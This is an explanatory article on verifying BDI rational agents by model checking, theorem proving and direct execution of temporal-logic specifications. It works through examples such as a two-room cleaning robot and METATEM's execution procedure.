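# Model checking, direct execution and theorem proving in the verification of rational agents

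## What does it mean to verify a rational agent?

In computer science, a rational agent is a program that chooses its actions based on explicitly represented beliefs, goals and intentions. Verifying the agent means proving mathematically that its behaviour has a stated property, for instance that a cleaning robot with a flat battery always ends up recharging it. Most programmers instead test a program by running it on a reasonable variety of inputs and fixing whatever goes wrong. Testing can miss failures on inputs that nobody tried, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* points out, and this is a serious gap in a safety-critical system.

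Rational agents differ from other programs in that the property being verified can concern the agent's reasoning as well as its movements. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". Engineers can check this against the agent's own program code before switching the machine on. Because the property concerns only what the agent believes, a rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it while standing in the wrong place. A proof of this kind covers the agent's decisions given its beliefs, and conclusions about the outside world need further assumptions about sensors and motors.

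### Belief, desire and intention

The terms belief, desire and intention (BDI) come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do, which AI researchers adapted into a design for programs. Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings, desires are the situations it wants, and intentions are the desires it has committed to. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) surveys the logics that grew out of this theory.

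Bratman's distinctive claim was that intention does not reduce to belief and desire. A desire may influence conduct, but an intention controls it. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a trip to Paris. Someone who merely wants to go next spring may do nothing about it, while someone who intends to go will settle on a weekend, choose the train over the plane and book a hotel. After choosing the train, that person has no reason to look at flights. Such commitment makes sense for any agent with limited time to think, because it cannot work out the best course of action afresh at every moment. On Bratman's account, the agent abandons an intention only when it has achieved it, believes it impossible to achieve, or gives up a larger intention that this one served.

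### Operators for time

Commitment concerns what an agent goes on doing, so a logic of agents needs a way to talk about time. Temporal logic, which Arthur Prior founded in the 1950s and Amir Pnueli brought to the analysis of programs in 1977, adds operators to ordinary logic for this purpose. A computer scientist usually reads them over the successive states of a running system:

- X p, "next p": p is true in the state that follows this one.
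- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque used these operators to turn Bratman's idea of commitment into a definition, which Meyer and colleagues give in a slightly simplified form. An agent has p as an achievement goal when it prefers that p eventually be true and believes that p is false at present. The goal is persistent if, in addition,

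AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p).

In words, the agent keeps p as its achievement goal until it believes that p is true or believes that p will always be false. The formula includes two of Bratman's grounds for giving up an intention, success and impossibility. It has no clause for dropping a goal because the larger purpose behind it has gone. Since "until" requires its right-hand side to become true eventually, a persistent goal in this sense cannot last forever.

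A formula in Pnueli's linear-time logic LTL describes a single sequence of states, one complete run of the system. Branching-time logics treat the future as a tree of alternative runs. One of them, CTL, puts "on every path" (A) or "on some path" (E) directly in front of each temporal operator. For example, the CTL formula AG EF battery means that from every state the agent can reach, some course of events leads to a charged battery, which no LTL formula can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) covers both families and CTL*, a richer logic that contains both LTL and CTL.

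### The cleaning agent

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues use a vacuum cleaner that looks after two rooms as their example in *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*. They write its program in SimpleAPL, a simplified version of the agent programming languages 3APL and 2APL. The program is short enough to give in full.

The agent can hold five beliefs: room1 and room2 (its own location), clean1 and clean2 (the state of each room), and battery (the battery has charge). It believes whatever is in a stored set and treats anything missing from that set as false. At the start the set contains room1 and battery, so the agent assumes that it is in room 1, the battery has charge, and both rooms are dirty. Its goals are clean1 and clean2.

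It has four actions. One of them, suck, has a different effect in each room, which makes five specifications in all:

| Action | What the agent must believe | How its beliefs change |
|---|---|---|
| moveR | room1 | adds room2, removes room1 |
| moveL | room2 | adds room1, removes room2 |
| suck | room1 and battery | adds clean1, removes battery |
| suck | room2 and battery | adds clean2, removes battery |
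| charge | battery is absent | adds battery |

Cleaning one room drains the battery completely. Otherwise the agent could clean one room, move to the next and finish, and there would be little to verify.

Three planning rules connect goals to actions. Each has a goal on the left (which the programmer may leave out), then a condition on beliefs, then a plan:

```
clean1 <- battery | if room1 then {suck} else {moveL; suck}
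clean2 <- battery | if room2 then {suck} else {moveR; suck}
       <- -battery | if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}
```

When the agent has the goal of cleaning room 1 and its battery is charged, it sucks if it is already in room 1, and otherwise moves left and then sucks. The rule for room 2 is the mirror image. The charging rule has no goal attached and applies whenever the battery is flat. It sends the agent to room 2 before charging, although the specification of charge would allow charging anywhere. The socket may be in room 2, but only this rule indicates that.

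The program allows more than one run. At the start both cleaning rules apply, and the program gives neither priority. If the agent picks the rule for room 1, it performs the suck action and its beliefs become room1 and clean1. The agent drops any goal it believes is achieved, so clean1 disappears from its goals. The battery is now flat, so only the charging rule applies.

This description assumes that the agent finishes one plan before it adopts another. Alechina and colleagues also define an interleaved strategy, in which several plans can be in progress at once. The cleaning agent could then adopt both cleaning plans while the battery was full, and the suction in one plan would use up the power that the other needs. Any claim about what the agent will do therefore depends on both its program and the strategy for executing it.

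The agent loosely fits Bratman's account. Its stored beliefs are beliefs, its goals serve as desires, and a plan that it has adopted but not yet finished is closest to an intention. Unlike Bratman's agent, it drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it, so it cannot give up on a room that it cannot clean. That case does not arise in the example, because Alechina and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent's beliefs are always correct and its actions always succeed. Under these assumptions, "the agent believes room 1 is clean" and "room 1 is clean" are equivalent, and the rover's difficulty disappears. They note that one could relax the assumptions by adding the state of the environment to the model.

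Alechina and colleagues argue that the logic needs special operators for belief and goals because ordinary variables would hide the connection between the two. If u1 stood for "the agent believes p" and u2 for "the agent has p as a goal", p would no longer appear in either variable, making it awkward to state a general principle such as "no agent has as a goal what it already believes". With operators, this principle can be written as B p → ¬Goal p.

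### Three questions about one agent

People use "verification" for several different computations, which are easy to confuse because they all involve a "model". A model is a set of states with transitions between them, each state labelled with the facts true in it. The computations differ in whether somebody supplies the model, the computer has to find one, or the claim is about all models.

Model checking starts from a model and a formula and asks whether the model satisfies the formula. For the cleaning agent, the model consists of every combination of beliefs, goals and unfinished plans that the program can reach from its starting point. A natural formula to check is

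AF (B clean1 ∧ B clean2),

that is, on every path the agent eventually believes that both rooms are clean. Since the model contains both choices at the start, the check has to cover both. The answer is a yes or a no about this program, started in room 1 with a charged battery.

Checking satisfiability means starting with only a formula and determining whether any model makes it true. Without the three planning rules, the cleaning agent is described only by requirements: both floors start dirty, a room becomes clean only when the agent sucks in that room, every suction empties the battery, and eventually both rooms are clean. A computer may be able to construct a sequence of states that meets all of these requirements. If it builds the sequence state by state, it is running a cleaning agent for which no programmer wrote a plan. This is the idea behind direct execution, in which a logical specification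 serves as the program.

Validity is the question behind theorem proving: does the formula hold in every model of the axioms? The axioms in this case describe what the agent's actions do. Alechina and colleagues state their properties in propositional dynamic logic (PDL), where [π]A means that every execution of the program π from the present state leads to a state in which A is true. Let vac stand for one round of the cleaning program, in which the agent picks a rule that applies and carries out its plan, and let vac³ stand for three rounds. The question is then whether the axioms guarantee

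Goal clean1 ∧ Goal clean2 ∧ B battery ∧ B room1 → [vac³](B clean1 ∧ B clean2).

If the agent has both goals, has a charged battery and is in room 1, then after any three rounds it will believe that both rooms are clean.

A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so a procedure that decides satisfiability also decides validity, and vice versa. Many theorem provers therefore prove a formula by trying to build a model of its negation and failing. Model checking is different because the model is part of the input. A formula that follows from the axioms holds in the cleaning agent's own model, since that model satisfies them, but a formula that holds in that model may not follow from the axioms.

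In every state the program reaches from its start, the agent believes it is in exactly one room, because each move removes one location as it adds the other. A model checker that explores those states will confirm this. But the action specifications alone do not rule out a state in which the agent believes it is in both room1 and room2. Both specifications of suck would apply in that state, which SimpleAPL does not permit. Someone proving properties from axioms therefore has to exclude the case explicitly, and Alechina and colleagues do so with a domain axiom.

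### What the answers cost

The three questions also differ in how much computation they take to answer. In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave a CTL model-checking algorithm whose running time is linear in both the size of the state graph and the size of the specification. They presented it as a practical alternative to constructing proofs by hand or with a mechanical theorem prover, at least for many finite-state systems.

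Satisfiability is harder to decide because no model is given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a crude method for PDL that runs two searches in parallel. One lists everything provable from the axioms and answers "unsatisfiable" if the negation of the formula is among them. The other lists finite models and answers "satisfiable" if one of them satisfies the formula. Every satisfiable PDL formula has a finite model, so one of the searches must stop. A sharper theorem bounds the size of the model to look for, but the bound is exponential in the length of the formula. Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner proved in 1979 that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, and Vaughan Pratt found an algorithm that matches this bound. For CTL, Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, likewise proved that small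 models suffice and gave an exponential-time algorithm.

First-order logic adds variables and quantifiers, so a specification can cover every room of a building without listing the rooms. But Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is valid (Vardi, *From Philosophical to Industrial Logic*). A search through proofs will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence, but it may run forever on an invalid one, and there is no bound on the size of models that would tell the user when to stop.

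| Question | Logic | Standard result | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this model satisfy the formula? | CTL | Linear in model size times formula length | Twice the model takes about twice the time |
| Does some model satisfy it? | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough, though the time may grow exponentially |
| Does some model satisfy it? | CTL, PDL | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential time is enough and, in the worst case, unavoidable |
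| Does it hold in every model? | First-order logic | Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer for every sentence |

For LTL, CTL and PDL, deciding validity is in the same complexity class as deciding satisfiability, because a program can test the negated formula for satisfiability and reverse the answer.

The top row understates the difficulty because it measures time against the size of the model, which can be exponentially larger than the program that generates it. The difficulty also depends on the logic. CTL* can express everything that CTL and LTL can, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its model checking problem is in PSPACE and its satisfiability problem is in doubly exponential time. All of these figures are for logics of time and action alone, without operators for belief, desire or intention.

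## Why did researchers turn to finite models and executable fragments?

By the mid-1990s, many builders of agent systems doubted that agent logics had any practical use. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who worked on both the logics and the systems, report in *BDI Agents* (1995) the complaint that logics combining several attitudes lacked complete axiomatizations and that nobody could compute with them efficiently. A complete axiomatization is a set of axioms and rules from which every valid formula follows. Without one, a theorem prover can miss valid formulas.

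Some researchers responded by keeping the expressive logics but evaluating formulas in a finite model instead of proving them. Others restricted the logic to a fragment that an agent could execute.

### Possible worlds for belief, desire and intention

Agent logics usually define belief through possible worlds. In the simplest version, a world is one complete way things might be, and an accessibility relation B links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. The agent believes p if p is true in all of them:

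w ⊨ Bel p exactly when v ⊨ p for every world v with (w, v) in B.

Suppose a robot in room 1 can see that the room is clean but has no information about room 2. B then leads to two worlds, one where room 2 is clean and one where it is dirty. Room 1 is clean in both, so Bel clean1 is true. Neither Bel clean2 nor Bel ¬clean2 is true, so the robot has no opinion about whether room 2 is clean. The SimpleAPL cleaning agent can never be undecided in this way, because it treats anything missing from its stored set as false.

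Desire and intention have accessibility relations, D and I, which work in the same way. Rao and Georgeff show how all three relations could arise from a decision tree, in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events. They remove the chance events by making a separate tree for each way chance could turn out. Each tree contains only the agent's choices and counts as one possible world. B leads to the trees that might be the actual one, D to versions that contain the desired paths, and I to versions that contain only the best paths.

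In one example, an air traffic system has a separate agent for each arriving aircraft. The agent is uncertain about the wind, so there is a world for each wind velocity it might meet at a given point on the route. The branches in each world are the speeds and altitudes the agent could choose. The desire worlds keep only the branches that reach the airport at the desired time, and the intention worlds keep only the best of those, judged by criteria such as fuel consumption and aircraft performance.

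A world in this semantics is therefore a tree of possible futures, and the accessibility relations can change over time. Bel p is true in world w at time t if p is true at t in every world that B links to w at that time. La Torre and Parlato (2020), in *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities*, adapt Rao and Georgeff's example of a robot that fetches beer and answers the door. The robot does not know whether there is beer in the refrigerator or whether anyone is at the door, so there are four worlds, and B leads to all of them at the start. If the robot finds the refrigerator empty, B leads only to the two worlds without beer, and from then on the robot believes that there is none. When the doorbell rings, B stops leading to the worlds with nobody at the door. It leads to them again after the robot has opened the door.

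Conditions on the relations correspond to principles about the attitudes. If B always leads to at least one world, the agent cannot believe both p and ¬p. If B is transitive, then whenever the agent believes p, it also believes that it believes p. Other conditions connect two attitudes. "Strong realism" requires an agent that desires to achieve p to believe that p is an option. "Weak realism" requires only that such an agent not believe that ¬p is inevitable. Rao and Georgeff obtain twelve BDI systems by varying such connections, and deny that any one system is right for every agent.

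### Perfect reasoners

This definition of belief makes every agent a perfect reasoner. If an agent believes p and believes p → q, both are true in every world it considers possible, so q is also true in those worlds and the agent believes q. The same argument applies to chains of inference of any length, so anyone who believes the axioms of a mathematical theory also believes all of its theorems. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

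The definition has the same effect on intentions. Every suction drains the cleaning agent's battery. If this is true in all the worlds that I leads to, an agent that intends to clean room 1 by suction also intends to drain its battery, though most people would call the draining a side effect.

Omniscience makes the logic a poor basis for a program. Even one belief has infinitely many consequences, so no program can store them all, and working out on request whether something follows from first-order beliefs is undecidable. The logic can also mislead a designer who uses it only to describe an agent from outside. The designer may correctly derive that an agent with certain beliefs also believes q, while the running program has never drawn the inference and acts as if q were false.

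Some researchers avoided omniscience by representing an agent's beliefs as an explicit list of sentences. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logic in distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this works. But they object that an arbitrary list supports no inferences between attitudes, such as from what an agent intends to what it believes possible. They give this as one reason the approach attracted little attention.

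### No worlds in the program

The other defect is that the program does not determine the accessibility relations. The cleaning agent's memory holds beliefs, goals and planning rules, but no worlds or links between them. A logician can define a relation B that fits the belief set, but more than one will fit. B must also specify what the agent believes about its own beliefs and about the future, and the program stores nothing about either.

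Joseph Halpern and his colleagues developed the standard solution for knowledge, as opposed to belief, called "interpreted systems". It starts from the set of all runs of a program. Two moments, in the same run or in different ones, are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state (roughly, the contents of its memory) is the same at both. The agent knows p at a given moment if p is true at every moment it cannot distinguish from that one. The program's runs and local states determine which moments are indistinguishable, so nobody has to invent a relation.

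This construction does not extend directly to belief. The present moment is always indistinguishable from itself, so whatever the agent knows must be true, but an agent can believe something false. The construction also provides no relation for desire or intention.

### What is an agent logic for?

How much these defects matter depends on the job that the logic has to do. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, in their survey *Towards a Logic of Rational Agency* (2003), set out the possible jobs side by side:

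| Use of the logic | What happens | When the logical reasoning takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A designer states what the agent should do, and programmers write code to match | During design |
| Direct execution | An interpreter runs the specification itself | While the agent is acting |
| Compilation | A translator turns the specification into a simpler machine, such as a circuit | Before the agent starts |
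| Axiomatic verification | A person or a prover derives a property from axioms that describe the program | Usually before the agent starts |
| Model checking | An algorithm evaluates a property in a model of the program | Usually before the agent starts |

Direct execution is the only one of the five in which the agent has to wait for the logic to produce an answer. Singh and colleagues similarly distinguish between a logic that the agent uses in its own reasoning and a logic that a designer uses to reason about the agent. An agent needs each answer in time to respond to its surroundings, while a designer can leave a computer running overnight. They conclude that the designer's use is more practical, at least when the logic is expressive. They would have liked one language to serve both purposes, but thought the trade-off between expressiveness and computability made this largely infeasible.

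Compilation avoids the wait by doing all the reasoning in advance. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used this approach to build digital machines that stored no formulas but whose states provably carried information about the environment. Because the translator has to anticipate every situation the machine could meet, the approach suits agents with a limited repertoire.

### The case for models

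AI researchers usually represent what an agent knows as a list of formulas. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin and colleagues, 1994) describes this approach as one in which the agent knows a fact if the fact can be proved from the list. *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto* (Halpern and Vardi, 1991) argues for representing the agent's knowledge by a semantic model instead, and checking whether the agent knows something by evaluating the corresponding formula in that model.

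A small example shows the difference. Suppose a robot knows that it is in room 1, that its battery has charge, and that at least one of the two rooms is clean. As a list, this is

room1, battery, clean1 ∨ clean2.

To determine whether the robot knows clean2, a prover searches for a derivation of clean2 from the list, and to answer "no" it must establish that none exists. A further problem arises when the question is part of a larger formula, such as "the robot does not know that room 2 is clean". That formula does not follow from the list by ordinary deduction, because clean2 could be added to the list without contradiction. Proving it requires an extra rule stating that the robot knows only what the list implies.

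The corresponding model has three worlds, all with the robot in room 1 and its battery charged. Only room 1 is clean in the first world, only room 2 in the second, and both in the third. Since room 2 is dirty in the first world, the robot does not know clean2, and the statement about the robot's ignorance is true in the model without an extra rule.

To check a larger formula, the algorithm starts with its smallest parts, marks the worlds in which each is true, and works up to the whole. It marks a world with "the agent knows p" exactly when every world accessible from it is already marked with p. As in CTL model checking, the running time is linear in the size of the model and the size of the formula. By contrast, deciding validity in the standard logics of knowledge for two or more agents is PSPACE-complete.

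The robot in the model is still a perfect reasoner, since it counts as knowing anything true in all three worlds. But this omniscience is less of a problem here, because the algorithm evaluates only the formula in question and doesn't have to generate the consequences of what the robot knows.

Models can be very large. Leaving 20 independent facts open does not lengthen a list of formulas, but the corresponding model needs 2²⁰ worlds, or just over a million. The advantage over proof therefore depends on finding a model that is small or has a compact representation.

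### Model checking with beliefs, desires and intentions

Two years later, Rao and Georgeff's *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993) gave model-checking algorithms for BDI logics. The algorithms ran in linear time for one logic and polynomial time for another, results that Rao and Georgeff called encouraging for the practical use of such logics. According to La Torre and Parlato, the paper treated model checking for CTL, a branching-time logic, with added operators for belief, desire and intention, and its polynomial-time algorithm requires each world to contain only finitely many points in time.

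With this restriction, the input is the whole tree of futures, written out in full. That is reasonable for a decision tree with a few choices. But if an agent has two options at each step, a tree covering 20 steps already has about two million points. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore still take time exponential in the number of steps. The restriction also excludes agents that run indefinitely, such as a robot that must clean a room whenever it gets dirty.

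La Torre and Parlato removed the restriction by describing each world as a finite set of states whose transitions may form loops, so a few states can represent an infinite tree. Finite automata record which worlds are accessible after each sequence of events. They proved that model checking on this kind of input is PSPACE-complete for CTL with the three attitudes. Without the attitudes, CTL model checking takes polynomial time, so the attitudes make the problem harder on compactly described models, unless PSPACE equals P. For CTL*, model checking is PSPACE-complete with or without the attitudes.

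The extra computation comes from following all the worlds at once. To evaluate a belief after the doorbell has rung and the robot has opened the door, the algorithm needs the state of every accessible world after those same events. It therefore builds a graph in which each node records the current world, the state of every world, and the states of the three automata for belief, desire and intention. Ten worlds with three states each allow 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations, although many may be unreachable. The running time is exponential in the number of worlds but polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the automata.

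These results are compatible with Rao and Georgeff's because the two papers measure different inputs. In 1993 the modeller had to build the tree, however large, before the algorithm started, so the algorithm's running time did not include that work.

### Where does the model come from?

Checking a given BDI model took little computation, but Van der Hoek and Wooldridge saw a larger problem than running time, which was that nobody could say how to obtain the model from an agent's program. Two years later, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005) made the same complaint in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, writing that it was "still not clear" how to get the three accessibility relations from specific agent programs.

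In the beer-fetching robot example, La Torre and Parlato wrote into the model the rule that after the doorbell rings, B leads only to worlds with somebody at the door. If a real robot's program failed to update its beliefs when the bell rang, a correct checking algorithm run on the hand-drawn model would still report that the robot believes someone is there, because the model would not match the program.

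Singh and colleagues were less worried that model checking needs a model as an additional input. They said this was not a problem in several cases where a designer wants to validate a given agent in a given environment, because the model "can be derived given knowledge of the agent and its environment". This is convincing for the transitions, which follow from the program's instructions and from assumptions about what its actions do. But it is less convincing for the belief, desire and intention relations, because a program can determine every action of an agent without determining those relations.

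Su and colleagues tried to close the gap by extending interpreted systems. In their account, an agent has a set of runs that it believes possible, a set that it desires, and a set that matches its intentions. The agent believes p if, in every run in the belief set, p is true whenever the agent's local state is the same as it is now. Since a run in the belief set need not actually happen, the agent can be wrong.

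They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a single room. The belief set contains the runs in which the room starts dirty, including some in which it stays dirty forever. The desire set contains the believed runs in which the room eventually becomes clean. In every run in the intention set, the room is clean by the second moment and stays clean. Every desired run must also be in the belief set, but an intended run need not be, because an agent's actions may have results it did not foresee.

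The construction makes belief a property of computations and lets a checker use the compact symbolic representations of mainstream model checking. But someone still has to provide the three sets of runs, which Su and colleagues obtain from three additional finite-state programs per agent, one for each attitude. They say that deriving the model from a C or Java program would be satisfying, but they use abstract finite-state programs for simplicity. The modeller therefore has to write a program for what the agent believes instead of defining a relation, and the code that controls the agent does not contain such a program.

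An agent in this model can also reach a local state that occurs in none of its believed runs. It then believes every formula, including contradictions, because there are no relevant moments at which a formula could be false. Su and colleagues fix this by giving the agent several belief sets in a fixed order. The agent uses the first one compatible with what it observes.

### Agents that can run

Rao and Georgeff also wanted to build agents. In their 1995 paper they ruled out using a theorem prover as the agent's reasoning mechanism, even one extended to handle time and belief. Such a prover could take unbounded time, and an agent that takes too long to think cannot react to changes. They accepted using a prover "off-line" to reason about the agent.

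Rao and Georgeff's abstract design for a BDI agent is a loop. In each cycle, the agent reads new events, generates options and adds some of them to its intentions. It then performs an action if an intention requires one, and collects any events that have since occurred. Finally, it drops desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. The loop follows the theory closely and so assumes omniscience, meaning that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must include all their own logical consequences. As Rao and Georgeff acknowledge, the proof procedures this requires are not computable.

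They got a working system by restricting what the agent can represent:

- Beliefs are simple facts about the current state of the world, or negations of such facts, with no variables. The agent cannot store "room 1 or room 2 is dirty", or "if the battery is flat, the motor will stop".
- Knowledge of how to achieve things goes into plans. A plan names the event that triggers it, a condition that must be true before it can start, and a body of actions and subgoals.
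- An intention is a stack of partly executed plans, much like the stack a conventional programming language uses to keep track of procedure calls. The agent does not store the set of all futures compatible with its intention.

With these restrictions, the agent can look up whether it believes a fact. A programmer has also written the available ways to reach each goal in advance, so the agent no longer reasons from general principles about the best one. The SimpleAPL cleaning agent, with its stored facts and short list of planning rules, belongs to the same tradition.

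The air traffic system, OASIS, used this design. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once and, when Rao and Georgeff wrote, was undergoing trials at Sydney airport on live radar data. An aircraft can often meet its arrival time in several ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but the programmers had decided in advance to give the aircraft agents plans for only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. In a separate air combat simulator, replacing FORTRAN rules with plans cut the time needed to change a pilot's tactics from two months to less than a day. Both cases are evidence that people could build and modify large systems in this style, but neither involved a proof that an agent had a particular property.

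Michael Fisher kept more of the logic in his language Concurrent METATEM. Its programs are temporal-logic specifications that the system executes directly. Rao and Georgeff considered this approach unsuitable for applications where the environment changes about as fast as the system can complete a computation cycle.

In 1996 Rao started from the program instead, with AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language based on the BDI systems already in use. He defined precisely how its programs run, then described parts of the program's state as beliefs, desires and intentions. This approach also helps with verification. If an agent's beliefs are a stored set of facts, then "the agent believes p" can mean that p is in the set, without an accessibility relation. A semantics that defines attitudes by the agent's actual data structures is called grounded.

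### Generality or expressiveness

A model-checking result applies only to the model that was checked. If the cleaning agent's model includes only a start in room 1 with a charged battery, the result does not cover the same program starting with a flat one. A designer who adds a third room needs a new model and a new check, and checking buildings one at a time will never establish that the program works for any number of rooms. A proof from axioms could cover every case, if someone found one. In return for the narrower result, model checking lets the designer state the property in a rich language that can express beliefs about the future or about other agents' beliefs.

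A restricted language such as AgentSpeak(L) limits what an agent can represent. Suppose the cleaning agent's dust sensor reports that one of the two rooms is dirty, but not which one. The agent cannot represent that information directly. A programmer can add a special fact such as dust_somewhere and write a plan that inspects both rooms when the fact appears. The agent will then behave sensibly, but if it finds room 1 clean, it cannot conclude that the dust is in room 2 unless the programmer has also written a rule for that.

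## How is a logical specification run as an agent?

Rao made AgentSpeak(L) executable by restricting what an agent could represent. METATEM, on which Fisher's Concurrent METATEM is based, keeps all of linear temporal logic. *An introduction to executable temporal logics* (Fisher, 1996) defines executing a formula as building a model of it, so an interpreter given F clean1 has to produce a run in which room 1 becomes clean.

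### Separating past from future

The idea goes back to the logician Dov Gabbay. Gabbay (1989), in *The declarative past and imperative future*, gave the approach its name: the program checks whether statements about the past are true, and makes statements about the future true. This only works if the two can be pulled apart, and many natural formulas mix them. Take "the robot will eventually send a report, having charged its battery by then". With O p for "p is true now or was true earlier", this is

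F(report ∧ O charge).

The interpreter cannot yet evaluate the O part, because some of the period it covers still lies ahead. But the formula is equivalent to

(O charge ∧ F report) ∨ F(charge ∧ F report).

Either the robot has already charged and only needs to report, or it will charge later and report after that. No part of the new formula refers to both the past and the future. By the separation theorem, every formula of linear temporal logic with past and future operators can be rewritten as an equivalent formula of this kind.

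Propositional logic does the rest. Any such combination can become a conjunction of disjunctions, each with a backward-looking part and a forward-looking part. Since ¬A ∨ B means the same as A → B, each disjunction is a rule of the form

condition on the past → constraint on the future.

The interpreter extends a run by comparing the left-hand side of each rule with the history and imposing the right-hand sides of the rules that match. Gabbay's language, USF, had only a few temporal operators. In *MetateM*, Barringer, Fisher and colleagues (1990) developed it into a language with more operators and a better-defined way of executing them.

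### Three kinds of clause

Comparing rules with the history would normally mean storing the history. Fisher's separated normal form (SNF) avoids this by doing without past operators and using extra propositions as memory. To record that the robot has charged at some earlier time, the programmer (or a translator) introduces a proposition charged with four clauses:

```
start                → ¬charged
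charge               → X charged
charged              → X charged
(¬charged ∧ ¬charge) → X ¬charged
```

The current state then contains everything about the past that the rules need. Similar devices replace G and U. Fisher notes in *Implementing Temporal Logics* that translating an arbitrary formula takes only polynomial time.

After translation, every clause has one of three forms, in which each k and l is a proposition or its negation:

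| Clause | Form | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | start → l₁ ∨ … ∨ lₙ | The first state |
| Step | k₁ ∧ … ∧ kₘ → X(l₁ ∨ … ∨ lₙ) | The state after any state in which the left side is true |
| Eventuality | k₁ ∧ … ∧ kₘ → F l | Some present or later state |

The proposition `start` is true only in the first state, so clauses conditioned on it constrain only that state. The other clauses apply at every moment of the run. Dixon and Fisher, in *On and On the Temporal Way*, use this normal form for both proof and execution.

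Part of the cleaning agent's task looks like this, with suck1 standing for suction in room 1:

```
start                → ¬clean1
start                → F clean1
clean1               → X clean1
(¬clean1 ∧ ¬suck1)   → X ¬clean1
```

Without the last clause, the interpreter could satisfy the goal by setting clean1 to true in the next state, because nothing in the specification would connect a clean floor with suction. In SimpleAPL, the action specifications provided that connection.

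### Building the next state

In the University of Liverpool technical report *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, Fisher gives an execution procedure for clauses in this form. The interpreter keeps the current state and a list of outstanding obligations, which are things that an eventuality clause has required but that have not yet happened.

1. Choose truth values that satisfy the initial clauses. This is state 0, and the list is empty.
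2. Find every step clause whose left side is true in the current state, and collect the right sides as constraints on the next state.
3. Find every eventuality clause whose left side is true in the current state, and add its obligation to the end of the list.
4. Go through the list from the front. If an obligation is consistent with the constraints collected so far, add it to them and remove it from the list. Otherwise leave it there.
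5. Choose truth values that satisfy all the constraints. This is the next state.
6. If there is a contradiction, or an obligation has been outstanding for too long, go back to the most recent choice with an untried alternative. If no alternatives remain, stop, because nothing satisfies the specification.
7. Otherwise repeat from step 2.

Most of the choices arise from disjunctions. A clause that ends in X(p ∨ q) lets the interpreter make p true, q true or both. Step 4 depends on a different choice, which comes from the equivalence

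F p ↔ p ∨ X F p.

The interpreter can satisfy F p by making p true at once or by passing the same obligation on to the next state. METATEM fulfils as many obligations as it can in each state and postpones the rest.

### A manager with two requests

Suppose a program manages one resource, such as a printer, for two clients, A and B. It must eventually answer every request but can serve only one client at a time. Sometimes the printer goes down, and then neither client can have it in the next state. The specification has seven clauses:

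```
1. start  → ¬grantA
2. start  → ¬grantB
3. true   → X(¬grantA ∨ ¬grantB)
4. down   → X ¬grantA
5. down   → X ¬grantB
6. reqA   → F grantA
7. reqB   → F grantB
```

The clients control reqA and reqB, and the printer controls down. The interpreter decides only the two grants. In the run below, both clients ask at the start, the printer goes down in state 1, and A asks again in state 2.

| State | Input | Obligations tried, in order | Made true | Still outstanding |
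|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reqA, reqB | none | neither grant | none |
| 1 | down | grantA, grantB | grantA | grantB |
| 2 | reqA | grantB | neither grant | grantB |
| 3 | none | grantB, grantA | grantB | grantA |
| 4 | none | grantA | grantA | none |

In state 0, clauses 6 and 7 both apply, so the interpreter has two obligations of the same age to try in state 1. It tries them in clause order. It can add grantA to the constraints without contradicting clause 3, but it cannot add grantB as well, so B has to wait.

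The printer is down in state 1, so clauses 4 and 5 rule out both grants in state 2. A's new request then adds a second obligation to the list, behind the one for B. In state 3 the interpreter tries grantB first and succeeds, so only ¬grantA can satisfy the disjunction in clause 3. A gets its second grant in state 4.

The specification requires only that each request eventually gets an answer. The queueing comes from how the interpreter orders its obligations.

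### Obligations that stay unmet

An interpreter that never granted anything would not violate any clause in any single state. At every step it could choose X F p from F p ↔ p ∨ X F p and postpone the obligation again. The infinite run would violate clauses 6 and 7, but no finite part of it would show the violation. METATEM needs protection against two ways this can happen.

One problem is starvation. If the manager always tried grantA first and A sent a request in every state, B would wait forever. Trying the oldest obligation first prevents this, because newer requests cannot displace the obligation at the front of the list. That obligation can fail only when the step clauses rule it out.

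The other is an earlier choice that has made the obligation impossible to meet. Fisher and Ghidini (2008), in *Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents*, illustrate this with a car. Turning on its engine leads in the next state to start_fails or started, and creates an obligation to make moving true eventually. Once start_fails is true, it stays true and the car cannot move. If the interpreter picks start_fails, no later state contains a contradiction, but in each one the interpreter first tries to make moving true and fails. It has to detect this, return to the disjunction and choose started.

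The loop check in step 6 detects obligations that have been outstanding too long. Every satisfiable formula of propositional temporal logic has a model consisting of a finite sequence of states followed by a finite loop that repeats forever. An interpreter can therefore calculate a bound from the size of the specification and backtrack when an obligation has been outstanding for longer than that.

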